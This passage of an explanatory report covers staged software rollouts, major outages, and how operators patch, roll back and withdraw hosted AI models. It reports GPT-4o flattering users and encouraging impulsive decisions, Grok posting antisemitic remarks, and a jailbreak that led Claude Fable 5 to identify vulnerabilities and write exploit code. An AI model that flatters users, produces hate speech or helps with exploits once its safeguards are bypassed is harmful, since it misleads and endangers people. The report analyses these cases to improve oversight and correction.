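| 3,000 machines | Almost 100% | 95% | 3% |
| 100,000 machines | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 63% |

One reason to use several stages rather than one large trial is that a fault that hits nearly every machine does 300 times as much damage in a first group of 3,000 as in a first group of ten, and the maker learns nothing more from it. Early stages will miss rare faults, but those faults also affect fewer machines. A fault that hits 1 in 100,000 would crash about ten machines out of a million.

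The formula assumes that the trial group resembles everyone else. If a fault affects only computers set to Japanese and the maker tests the update on its staff's computers in Texas, *p* may be zero for the trial group and close to 1 for customers in Tokyo. Some faults also need time or a particular event to appear, so the maker has to wait long enough at each stage and make sure somebody uses the new feature.

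Someone, or some automatic check, must also recognise the failure. If support staff connect only one crash in ten with the update, *p* is in effect ten times smaller, and the group has to grow from 3,000 machines to 30,000. Ordinary crashes also make a fault harder to recognise. Suppose 1 computer in 1,000 crashes on a normal day, so a group of 3,000 averages three crashes. A fault that hits another 1 in 1,000 raises the average to six, but even without the fault, the group would have six or more crashes about one day in twelve. Failures that produce no error message, such as a chatbot becoming less truthful after an update, are the hardest to catch.

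### Google Cloud, June 2025

Google's cloud services failed around the world in June 2025, even though Google had a staged rollout and an off switch. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reprints Google's incident report. The fault was in Service Control, a program that decides whether to allow each request that customers' software sends to Google's services. On 29 May Google added a new check to it and released the change region by region. The new code could crash on an empty field, but it ran only when a certain kind of policy was in force, and no such policy existed yet. This means *p* in the formula was zero throughout the rollout, so releasing to more regions would not have revealed the fault.

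On 12 June at about 10:45 am Pacific time, somebody added a policy with blank fields. Google's database copied it to every region within seconds, and Service Control began to crash everywhere. Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and finished switching off the new check within 40. Smaller regions recovered first. In some of the largest regions, so many copies of the program restarted together that they overloaded the database, and full recovery took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. Some products that relied on these services took longer. Gmail, Google Docs and Google's other office products were disrupted for about five hours (Google, 2025).

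Google said the code lacked two main safeguards: error handling for a blank field, and a feature flag, a setting that would have let Google turn on the check for its own projects first and then for customers one region at a time. Google believes a flag would have caught the problem before customers noticed. That seems right, provided the trial included a policy of the new kind. The company also promised to copy such data to its regions gradually and to have Service Control let requests through if one of its checks fails.

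The overloaded databases show that makers also need to spread out a recovery. The usual method is for each program to wait a random time before it retries, and to wait longer after each failure, but Service Control didn't do this. Google's status page was also down because it depended on the services that had failed, so customers waited about an hour for the first official notice.

Another outage, on 8 October 2026, did much less damage because it stayed in one region. A change to how Google's storage service distributed its work overloaded some machines in Iowa, and customers had trouble uploading files there for 12 and a half hours. Google Cloud (2026) reports that the trouble returned the next day for almost six hours because engineers had not completely rolled back one feature. A rollback also changes a running system, so it needs the same checks as an update.

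### Cloudflare, November 2025

Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025 was harder to diagnose. The company uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each visit to a customer's website is to come from a bot. The model uses a list of traits called features, and Cloudflare sends its whole network a new list every few minutes to keep up with changes in bots' behaviour.

That morning, engineers changed the permissions on a database. The program that generates the list then received duplicate entries, and the list grew beyond the 200 features that Cloudflare's software could hold. The main program for handling web traffic could not deal with an oversized list and crashed. Cloudflare (2025) says that the list normally has about 60 features and that the file doubled in size. Doubling would give only 120, so one of these numbers must be very approximate.

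Cloudflare was changing the database permissions gradually, which made this fault more confusing. The program produced a new list every five minutes, and the list was bad only if the query ran on an updated part of the database. The network failed, recovered and failed again as good and bad lists went out. Engineers suspected an attack, partly because Cloudflare's status page, which ran on another company's systems, happened to go down at the same time.

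Customers first saw errors at 11:28 UTC, and an automated test detected the problem within three minutes. But Cloudflare didn't stop sending out new lists until 14:24, and most traffic recovered after it restored an old list at 14:30. By then the disruption had lasted about three hours, although the company later described it as two hours and ten minutes. Engineers took that long because they had to work out which change had caused the problem. If the list had gone to a few machines first, only those machines would have failed, and engineers would have quickly suspected the list.

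An older version of the traffic program, which some customers used, gave every visitor a score of zero instead of crashing. That score marked them as bots, so websites that had told Cloudflare to block bots turned away real people. A health check that counted only crashes and error messages would have missed this.

At the time, Cloudflare released its software in stages but sent settings and data everywhere within seconds. Google had released its code in stages but not its policy data. Engineers at both companies evidently regarded data as safer than code, as CrowdStrike's engineers had.

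On 5 December Cloudflare had another outage, which hit 28 percent of the applications on its network for about 25 minutes. Its staff were rushing to protect customers from a newly found flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites, and a settings change they made for this purpose caused the failure. The haste was understandable because attackers were already a threat, but a trial of only a few minutes would probably have revealed such a widespread fault.

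By May 2026 Cloudflare had extended staged rollouts, health checks and automatic rollback to most of its settings. If its software can't read a new list, it now keeps using the old one. If there is no old one, the software lets traffic through or blocks it, depending on what Cloudflare has decided in advance for each product. Letting traffic through makes sense when a bot detector breaks, but would be a bad choice for a program that checks passwords.

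Cloudflare also found that its security systems had locked its engineers out of the tools they needed during both outages. It set up emergency access to 18 important services and practised using it with more than 200 staff in April 2026. The company says the November fault would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system detected it. Nobody outside the company has tested that claim, but it follows from how a staged rollout works.

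### When the update comes from an attacker

An update channel can deliver an attacker's code as efficiently as the maker's. SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that organisations use to monitor their networks. Hackers broke into the system SolarWinds used to build its software and hid a back door in Orion updates released between March and June 2020. SolarWinds signed the updates with its real key, so customers' computers accepted them. The company estimated that up to 18,000 customers had installed an infected version. The White House said in February 2021 that the hackers had gone on to break into about 100 companies and nine federal agencies. The US government blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service.

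A staged rollout would not have helped much. The hidden code stayed inactive for up to two weeks after installation and then disguised its communications as normal Orion traffic, so the updated machines would have passed any ordinary health check. The attack came to light only in December 2020, when the security company FireEye investigated a breach of its own network.

Better protection has to come before the maker signs the update. For example, two separate teams or companies can build the program from the same source code and check that the results are identical. An attacker would then have to break into both build systems, or hide the back door in the source code itself, where other programmers might notice it. Customers can also limit what an updated program may do. Orion rarely needs to contact unfamiliar servers on the internet, so a network that blocked such connections would have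 stopped the back door from receiving commands.

Customers who were slow to update Orion in 2020 may have escaped the attack, but that is a poor reason to delay updates in general. Attackers exploit known flaws far more often than they tamper with updates. Di Tizio and colleagues found 162 campaigns in which hackers had exploited software flaws, and in 119 of them the hackers used only flaws that were already public.

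### Using more than one supplier

The CrowdStrike outage did not affect computers that ran another company's security software. An organisation could therefore reduce its risk of losing every computer at once by dividing them evenly between two suppliers. Suppose each supplier has a 1 percent chance per year of releasing an update that crashes every computer it reaches, and that their mistakes are independent. With one supplier, the organisation has a 1 percent chance per year of losing all its computers. With two, it has about a 2 percent chance of losing half of them, and a 0.01 percent chance that both suppliers fail in the same year, most likely on different days.

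The expected number of crashed computers is the same in both cases. Using two suppliers makes it much less likely that all the computers fail, but about twice as likely that some do, so the benefit depends on whether the organisation can function with half its computers. A hospital probably can if every ward has some of each kind. But if an airline uses one supplier for its check-in desks and the other for crew scheduling, and can't fly without both, a bad update from either supplier can ground it, so using two suppliers about doubles its risk of a complete stop.

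With a second supplier, the organisation also has to buy, learn and patch two products, and an attacker who needs only one way in can search both for flaws. The suppliers' mistakes may not be independent either, since both products may contain the same faulty code, as happened with Log4j.

Research on algorithms suggests that relying on one supplier can do harm even if nothing breaks. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) analyses a mathematical model in which two firms hire from the same pool of applicants. Each firm can rank them with a shared algorithm or with its own, somewhat less accurate, human judge. If both use the algorithm, they make the same mistakes, and the firm that chooses second gets no new information from its ranking. The two firms can then hire worse people overall than if both had used human judges, even though each firm does better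 with the algorithm whatever the other does.

The result is theoretical, and it doesn't hold if the algorithm is much more accurate than the judges. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) used real data to test a related effect, whether systems that share components tend to fail the same people, such as an applicant wrongly rejected by one company after another. Sharing training data reliably made these shared failures more common. Sharing an underlying AI model had mixed effects, which depended on how developers had adapted the model to each task. A company that buys two AI products therefore can't tell from their names how much protection it is getting against shared failures. It would need to know what data and models the suppliers used, or test whether the two products make mistakes on the same cases.

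## How is a hosted AI model patched?

The operator of a hosted model can correct it in minutes or in months, depending on which part of the system needs to change. The fastest corrections change who may use the model, what instructions it receives or which answers reach the user, without changing the model's weights. Retraining, which does change the weights, is the slowest. Any of these corrections can reach every user without anyone's consent, so the completion rate, the main problem in car recalls, hardly matters. Operators have had more trouble noticing faults and finding their causes than delivering corrections.

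### What the operator can change

If a chatbot gives instructions for making a poison when a request is worded oddly, the operator's quickest response is to block the account that made the request or cap the number of requests each account can send per hour. This takes minutes, but the fault remains, so anyone else who finds the same wording gets the same answer. If the request came through another company's app, the operator may be able to identify only the app, and blocking it would cut off all its other users.

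The operator can also change the system prompt, the standing instructions it places before each conversation. It could add a line forbidding the model to explain how to make poisons, and the line would take effect within hours at most. But a model doesn't follow instructions as reliably as a computer executes code. Some users will find a wording that gets around the new line, and the model may start refusing harmless requests, such as a parent asking which garden plants are toxic.

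A filter is a separate program, often a smaller AI model, that checks requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. An operator can quickly make an existing filter stricter, but a filter for a new kind of danger takes longer because it needs examples and testing. Filters also block some harmless requests. If 1 request in 100,000 is dangerous and the filter blocks 1 in 1,000 harmless requests, then out of a million requests it blocks at most 10 dangerous ones and about 1,000 harmless ones.

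A developer can send a request to a weaker model instead of blocking it, which is less frustrating for the user. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) describes how the AI company Anthropic did this with a powerful model it released in June 2026. Anthropic sent requests about cybersecurity or biology to a less powerful model and showed the user a notice. This is quick to set up if the weaker model is already running, but a biology student with an innocent question gets a worse answer.

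A rollback restores the model's earlier weights. In the one case that OpenAI has described in detail, this took about a day. A rollback removes every fault that the latest update introduced, including undiagnosed ones, but it also removes the update's improvements. It does not fix faults that the earlier version also has, such as giving out a recipe for poison.

In that case, the operator has to retrain the model, which can take weeks or months with testing. Retraining can also disrupt behaviour unrelated to poisons, because the same weights produce all the model's answers. It also may not remove the recipe from the model. O'Brien and colleagues note that one common method, which rewards the model for answers that people rate highly, steers it away from dangerous outputs without directly removing the capability behind them.

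### The deployment-corrections framework

In 2023, O'Brien and colleagues published a framework for what developers should do about a dangerous model after releasing it. There was very little public work on this at the time. The framework groups corrections by what the developer restricts.

| Restriction | Examples |
|---|---|
| Users | Block certain people or groups, or keep access only for an approved list |
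| Frequency | Cap the prompts per hour, the number of users or the number of apps built on the model |
| Capabilities | Filter answers, shorten the text the model can handle at once, or stop customers from training it further |
| Uses | Ban high-stakes applications, or cut the model off from web browsing and other tools |
| Shutdown | Take the model off the market, power it off, destroy it, or bar its return until an independent review approves it |

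Developers can combine these measures, for example by letting outside auditors use the full model while giving everyone else a version without web access. The table doesn't list changing the model's standing instructions, although developers have since corrected several faults that way.

The framework divides a developer's work into four stages. In the preparation stage, the developer works out what could go wrong, sets thresholds for acting and decides who has the authority to act. It also agrees on a fallback with customers who would be in danger if the model suddenly stopped. An emergency service, for example, might switch to an older model or to human operators. O'Brien and colleagues suggest writing these plans into contracts, so that customers can't object when the developer restricts the model.

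Monitoring combines automatic alerts with reports from users, researchers and the press. An alert threshold that is too low produces so many false alarms that staff learn to ignore them, while one that is too high can miss serious faults. In one of the paper's invented incidents, a model starts giving answers unrelated to the question, and the system automatically restricts access once people report 3 percent of answers as unsatisfactory. But people read only about a tenth of the faulty answers, because other software uses the rest. Even if they report every faulty answer they read, the restriction takes effect only when 30 percent of all answers are faulty.

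In the execution stage, the developer first contains the problem and then fixes its cause. If someone is using the model to design a pathogen, disabling their account may contain the problem. If they have already circulated the design, containment has failed, but the developer still needs to stop the model from helping the next person. During recovery, the developer tests the repaired model, ideally with outside experts, and works out why earlier checks missed the fault.

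The framework leaves out open-source models such as Meta's Llama 2, because their developers no longer control access to them.

Some of these ideas have since become company policy. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's safety policy required "rapid remediation" for models that needed its stronger safeguards. The company had to show that it would find and fix workarounds to those safeguards promptly enough to keep the workarounds from meaningfully helping anyone cause a catastrophe. This requirement set no deadline, but it tied the speed of a fix to the harm that a delay could cause. If Anthropic couldn't introduce the safeguards immediately, it could take interim measures, such as blocking answers or switching to a less capable model for a particular subject.

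The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July commits the company to keeping its filters against chemical and biological weapons at least as robust as the originals. Anthropic must also publish a risk report every three to six months and disclose important changes to its safeguards, so the public may learn of a weakened safeguard only months later. Anthropic says it can't guarantee that its defences will always hold against attackers who adapt. The policy deals with catastrophic risks, so it has little bearing on a chatbot that flatters its users.

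### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made ChatGPT excessively agreeable. The model behind it, GPT-4o, began to validate users' doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. VentureBeat (2025) reported that it even supported delusions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company had already made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since launching it in May 2024. For each update, OpenAI has the model write answers, scores them on qualities such as accuracy, safety and whether users like them, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also included changes meant to make better use of newer data and of the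 chatbot's memory of past conversations.

Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes together they weakened the main score, which had been limiting flattery. This is plausible because people often give a thumbs-up to an answer that agrees with them. But OpenAI called this an early assessment and didn't publish an experiment showing how much each change contributed.

Before release, the update generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests of the model's behaviour, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI had no test for flattery in its release process, although its staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The company gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' impressions and released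 the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

A larger trial would probably not have helped OpenAI. The trial measured whether users liked the new version, which was the wrong thing to measure because many people like being flattered. Adding users would only have made that measurement more precise.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. It watched users' reactions for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began to restore the earlier version. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file in 78 minutes, but that fault crashed computers, which made it much easier to recognise than a chatbot's tendency to agree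 too readily.

Two days after the rollback began, most people had only OpenAI's short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. OpenAI disclosed the testers' doubts in a longer account on 2 May. Both accounts come from the company, and neither estimates how many users acted on bad advice. Restoring the old model did not help someone who had already quit a job or stopped speaking to a relative because ChatGPT encouraged it.

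OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems as a reason to block a release, even when its metrics are good. It also said it would test for flattery, let volunteers try some updates first and announce even small changes. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle.

### Grok's old instructions

Faulty instructions can do as much damage as faulty training. Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to posts on the social network X. On 8 July 2025 it posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". According to xAI's explanation, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the company had changed a program that Grok relied on at about 11 pm Pacific time the night before, which accidentally restored old instructions. They were in use for 16 hours before xAI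 disabled Grok's replies.

xAI's engineers experimented with removing parts of the instructions until they had isolated three passages. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The others told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. Reflecting a post's tone is harmless if the post is about football, but if it is neo-Nazi propaganda, Grok may produce more of the same. xAI removed the old instructions and published the new ones.

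xAI corrected Grok without retraining it. But although the instructions were in plain English, xAI had to run experiments to find out which sentences mattered. Programmers can usually trace a crash to a particular operation, as CrowdStrike did with its missing 21st value. An instruction's effect is harder to trace because it depends on the model, the user's post and the other instructions.

### Why fixing a model differs from fixing code

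Faults in the weights are harder still to fix, because there is no line of code to correct. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an example. After the company launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" appeared 175 percent more often in ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI eventually traced much of the increase to an optional "Nerdy" personality. In training, the score meant to encourage that personality was also higher for answers with metaphors about goblins and similar creatures.

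Answers written with the Nerdy personality made up 2.5 percent of the total but contained 66.7 percent of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per answer as with other personalities. The remaining third appeared in answers where the user hadn't chosen the Nerdy personality. OpenAI found that the habit had spread during training, probably partly because it trained models on answers that earlier models had written.

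In March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, removed the score that favoured goblins and filtered mentions of such creatures out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 was already in training, and it mentioned goblins even more often than the model before it. OpenAI therefore added an instruction to Codex, its programming tool, to suppress these mentions. It also published a command that lets users delete the instruction.

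The instruction made the behaviour less common without changing the weights that produced it. Goblins are harmless, but a developer might deal with a dangerous ability in the same way. Filters also leave the weights unchanged. If a filter blocks 99 percent of requests for a poison recipe, the model can still write the recipe, and a determined user may need only about a hundred different attempts to get it. By contrast, a security patch for ordinary software can sometimes fix a vulnerability completely.

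A correction is also hard to test because testers can try only a sample of the questions people might ask. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a case from April 2026. To make its programming tool, Claude Code, write less, the company added an instruction that limited final answers to 100 words, unless the task needed more, and text between steps to 25 words. Several weeks of internal tests had found no problem. After users complained, Anthropic ran wider tests, one of which showed a 3 percent drop in performance. The company removed the instruction four days after releasing it.

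A small drop in performance after a patch is hard to distinguish from luck. Suppose a model solves 70 percent of programming tasks and a change lowers that to 67 percent. Testers would need about 3,800 tasks for each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the drop, with the usual 5 percent allowance for false alarms. They could use fewer if both versions attempted the same tasks. The result would apply only to tasks like the ones tested.

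Detecting rare dangerous answers takes even larger samples. Users who want such an answer try one wording after another until one works, then share it online. A test in which the model answers a million ordinary questions safely is therefore weak evidence of how it will respond to these users.

### When the product changes overnight

Shortening the model's answers was one of three changes that made Claude Code worse that spring. In an earlier one, on 4 March, Anthropic reduced the amount of reasoning the model did by default because long waits made the program appear frozen. Users complained that it seemed less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April. Users could have raised the setting themselves, but most kept the default.

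Another change, on 26 March, was meant to save money when someone returned to a conversation after an hour away. The program should have deleted the model's old reasoning once, but a bug made it do so again at every later turn, so the model kept losing the reasoning behind its earlier decisions. The bug passed human and automated reviews, automated tests, and trials by Anthropic's staff. Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce, and the company took more than a week to find the cause.

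The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline with no clear pattern. Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March but at first couldn't distinguish them from normal variation in user feedback. On 23 April it reset all subscribers' usage limits, which was in effect a small refund.

The table compares how long the faults in this section lasted.

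| Fault | Correction | Time from release to correction |
|---|---|---|
| Grok's hate speech | Replies disabled | 16 hours |
| GPT-4o's flattery | New instructions, then rollback | About 3 days, then about 5 |
| Claude Code's word limits | Instruction removed | 4 days |
| Claude Code's lost reasoning | Bug fixed | 15 days |
| Claude Code's reduced reasoning | Old default restored | 34 days |
| ChatGPT's goblins | Training changed | About 4 months, but too late for GPT-5.5 |

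Grok's fault was the most obvious, and xAI stopped it soonest. Subtler faults affected users for longer, even though the operators could change their products at any time. When Anthropic reduced reasoning, it knew exactly what it had changed but still took a month to decide that the change had been wrong. Hosting a model makes it much easier to apply a correction, but helps less with detecting the fault or deciding to act. These are only the cases that became public, so other, subtler faults may have lasted longer.

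Changes are especially hard for users to detect when the operator hides them. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it openly redirected questions about cybersecurity but secretly weakened the model's answers to some requests about building advanced AI. It expected the hidden restriction to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic and disclosed it only in a 319-page document. Goldman reports that researchers accused the company of "secret sabotage", and Anthropic agreed within about a day to make the restriction visible. Making a restriction visible helps people look for ways around it, but when it is hidden, researchers can't tell a deliberately poor answer from an ordinary mistake.

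Publishing the instructions helps outsiders notice some changes. In February 2025, users found a line in Grok's instructions telling it to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. According to Fortune (2025), an xAI engineer blamed a colleague who had recently joined from OpenAI, and said the company had removed the line as soon as people pointed it out. But published instructions wouldn't have revealed GPT-4o's flattery, because that came from the weights.

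Unannounced changes are a bigger problem for companies that build products on someone else's model. Suppose a clinic has tested a chatbot that summarises patients' notes, and the model's operator then updates it to give shorter answers. The summaries might start leaving out allergies, although the clinic has changed nothing. Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of tests on every change to Claude Code's instructions and to release riskier changes gradually. An operator could also let the clinic stay on the version it tested, but that version would keep its faults until the clinic agreed to move or the operator corrected it separately.

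## What happens when a hosted AI model is withdrawn?

The operator of a hosted model can cut off every user within hours, and can restore the model later because the operator still has the weights. Anthropic did both in the summer of 2026 with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, after an order from the US government. But people who were using the model harmlessly also lose access, which makes operators reluctant to withdraw it. Withdrawal also can't undo what users have already done with the model's answers.

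### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was open to everyone, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of organisations for defending computer systems.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials about something else. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, which he did the same day. On 12 June the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or take the models down. The Commerce Department then issued an export-control order.

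| Date (Eastern time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 11 June | Jassy tells officials about the bypass |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives the order |
| 12 June, 9:26 pm | Amazon's cloud service posts a notice that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access |
| 12 June, 9:59 pm | Requests sent directly to Anthropic begin to fail |
| 26 June | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
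| 30 June | The government lifts the order |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

Fable 5 became unavailable 4 hours and 38 minutes after the US government's order to suspend access arrived. Even Tesla's over-the-air Autopilot recall took much longer. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the time of the order. The time of the cut-off comes from the log of Willison (2026), a programmer whose blog post has the same title. He ran a script that sent the model a greeting about once a minute until it got an error message instead of a reply.

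Fable 5 was available for little more than three days before going offline for almost 19. *Fable's Return and Fallout* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes this as the first time government intervention had suspended general access to a model.

The withdrawal was reversible, but the model came back with a new filter, so users didn't get back quite the same product. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the filter blocks over 99 percent of attempts to use the technique that Amazon reported. Like the safeguards at launch, it passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. It also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic had said at launch that its safeguards intervened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average, but it gave no new figure when the model returned. Some users complained that Fable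 5 now refused basic biology questions and did less programming. Nobody seems to have measured the change, but Anthropic confirmed that some routine programming tasks would go to Opus 4.8.

### How serious was the bypass?

Amazon's researchers had found a way to word requests that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Both sides accept this, but they disagree about how much it would help an attacker.

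Administration officials believed it would help a great deal. They say Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that unlocked the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Tom's Hardware reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is serious.

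Anthropic says the technique revealed no abilities specific to Mythos 5. It tested at least eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, and every one could produce the same demonstration. If that is right, the withdrawal did little to protect anyone from this technique, because an attacker could have got the same help from Opus 4.8, which stayed online and which Anthropic suggested to users in its error message.

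Anthropic's view has some independent support. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, said in June that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read Amazon's report. In comments quoted in thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #3*, she says the researchers used code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws, and needed several manual steps to turn the model's answers into working scripts. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

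On the public evidence, Anthropic's account of this bypass is more convincing. But much of that evidence comes from Anthropic, including its statement that government testers found its old and new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". The next bypass may also be less limited. Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

The government may have had other reasons for acting. An official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, and a better filter would not have hardened them. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports a suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says officials didn't mention this suspicion when they discussed the bypass.

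The two sides also disagree about whether the order was necessary. Sacks alleges that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the bypass. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused and that officials gave no details in their first call. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, which relies on Politico's reporting, says officials spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to take Fable 5 down voluntarily. Herrera and Nolan's source says there was no communication before the warning. Whichever account is right, Anthropic could have withdrawn the model at any time and did so only under a legal order.

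### Why everyone lost access

The order applied only to foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that it didn't require a general shutdown. But the order took effect immediately and covered even Anthropic's foreign employees, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The company could comply only by cutting off all users, including Americans.

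Operators of hosted models don't usually need to know who their users are, but the June order distinguished between users by nationality. An operator that can't make that distinction is like a food company with no lot codes, which has to recall every jar. Anthropic could collect proof of nationality in future, but it says the model was deployed to hundreds of millions of people, so this would be a large intrusion on privacy to prepare for a rare event.

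Business customers would have faced the same difficulty. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that a company's internal tools may pass foreign employees' requests to the model without those employees logging in to it. Even if Anthropic had checked each account holder's nationality, it would have missed these employees.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft also offer Claude models through their own cloud services, so Anthropic couldn't withdraw the models just by closing its own website. Anthropic asked Amazon to revoke access "for all users in all regions", according to Amazon's notice, reproduced in Pingoru's *Amazon Bedrock — N. Virginia* (2026). Amazon posted the notice about four hours after the order arrived. GitHub (2026), which offered Fable 5 in its programming assistant Copilot, suspended it the same day and left the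 other Claude models running.

When the order ended, Anthropic restored its own services first and promised that access through its cloud partners would follow as quickly as possible. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) reports a test on 1 July in which the model worked on Amazon's service.

The partners cooperated quickly, but they had a strong reason to, because the government had restricted any transfer of the models. They might have taken longer if Anthropic had asked them to withdraw a profitable model over a fault that only Anthropic considered serious. An operator can reduce the risk of delay by writing a duty to withdraw into its contracts, as O'Brien and colleagues recommend for customers.

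### Dependence and fallback

Customers who lost Fable 5 mostly had to use another model. The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5* (2026), an article in a trade newsletter, says new requests automatically went to Opus 4.8. That may have been true of some products, but Willison's requests failed. A program that sent requests to Anthropic the same way would have stopped working until someone changed its settings, unless it already had a fallback.

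The withdrawal disrupted some customers' plans rather than working products. In Mint's *Indian AI startups confront new risks after Anthropic pulls Fable 5*, Suvrankar Datta of Ashoka University says his team had been about to test Fable 5 on medical questions and was now returning entirely to Opus 4.8. The founder of a legal technology company feared that the model would return only for Americans, putting his team at a disadvantage. That didn't happen, but he had to decide what to build before he could know.

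These effects were fairly mild because Fable 5 had been out for three days and Anthropic had a good substitute. Withdrawing a model that companies had used for a year would do much more damage. Suppose an insurer uses a model to process 10,000 claims a day, and staff must correct 5 percent of them. If the fallback model gets 10 percent wrong, staff must correct 1,000 claims a day instead of 500. The insurer then needs twice as many people to correct the errors and may not be able to find them overnight.

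A fallback model needs testing before anyone depends on it. National Law Review advises companies to find out which of their tools use the withdrawn model and what those tools do when it is unavailable. Some tools switch to the newest model automatically, so a company may come to rely on a model that nobody there chose. A fallback from the same operator doesn't help if all of that operator's services go offline. A second supplier solves that problem, but the customer has to rewrite and retest its instructions for a different model.

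Another option is to run an open-weight model, which no operator can switch off. The Chinese developer MiniMax promoted its M3 model on this basis during the suspension, according to The State of AI. The same property that attracts customers to such a model also prevents its developer from recalling it.

### Why operators hesitate

A withdrawal costs the operator money and gives competitors a chance to win its customers. Anthropic had recently filed to sell shares to the public after investors valued it at $965 billion, and Herrera and Nolan call the controls an existential threat to the company. So far there is little clear evidence of lasting damage. The Ukrainian news site 24tv.ua reports that Fable 5's share of US companies' spending on Anthropic's products levelled off at 11 percent after its return, based on transactions by 70,000 companies. But the report attributes this mainly to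 the model's high price, and OpenAI had released a cheaper rival in the meantime.

Even an operator that estimates the risks correctly may keep a dangerous model online for too long. Let *p* be the chance that leaving the model online causes serious harm, *H* the cost of that harm and *W* the cost of withdrawing the model. If the operator counted everyone's losses, it would withdraw the model when

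*p* × *H* > *W*

But if it expects to pay for only a fraction *s* of the harm, it has a financial reason to act only when

*s* × *p* × *H* > *W*

Suppose withdrawing a model costs $100 million, and leaving it online carries a 1 percent chance of $50 billion in harm. The expected harm is $500 million, so the operator should withdraw the model. But if the operator would have to pay for only a tenth of the harm, its own expected loss is $50 million, and it saves money by leaving the model online. In practice, the cost of withdrawal, *W*, also includes losses to customers. The operator may undercount those too, and so could withdraw a useful model too readily.

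### GPT-4o and its users

Users can also become attached to a particular model. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Many users protested that the new model felt colder or that they had lost something like a friend. The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said paying customers could have GPT-4o back. He later promised "plenty of notice" if the company ever retired it.

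OpenAI announced on 29 January 2026 that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users 15 days' notice. It said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day. ChatGPT had several hundred million users, so that could still be several hundred thousand people. Some of them protested again, but this time OpenAI went ahead with the removal.

OpenAI had rolled back GPT-4o's excessive flattery in April 2025. According to OpenAI, the users who wanted to keep the model liked its warmth and conversational style. Some families had sued the company, alleging that conversations with GPT-4o had contributed to relatives' suicides, which OpenAI disputes. If a model's warmth encourages people to depend on it too much, the users most at risk may also find its removal hardest. A sudden withdrawal could hurt them, but so could months of further use. The protests show that many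 users felt strongly, but not how many were better or worse off after the withdrawal.

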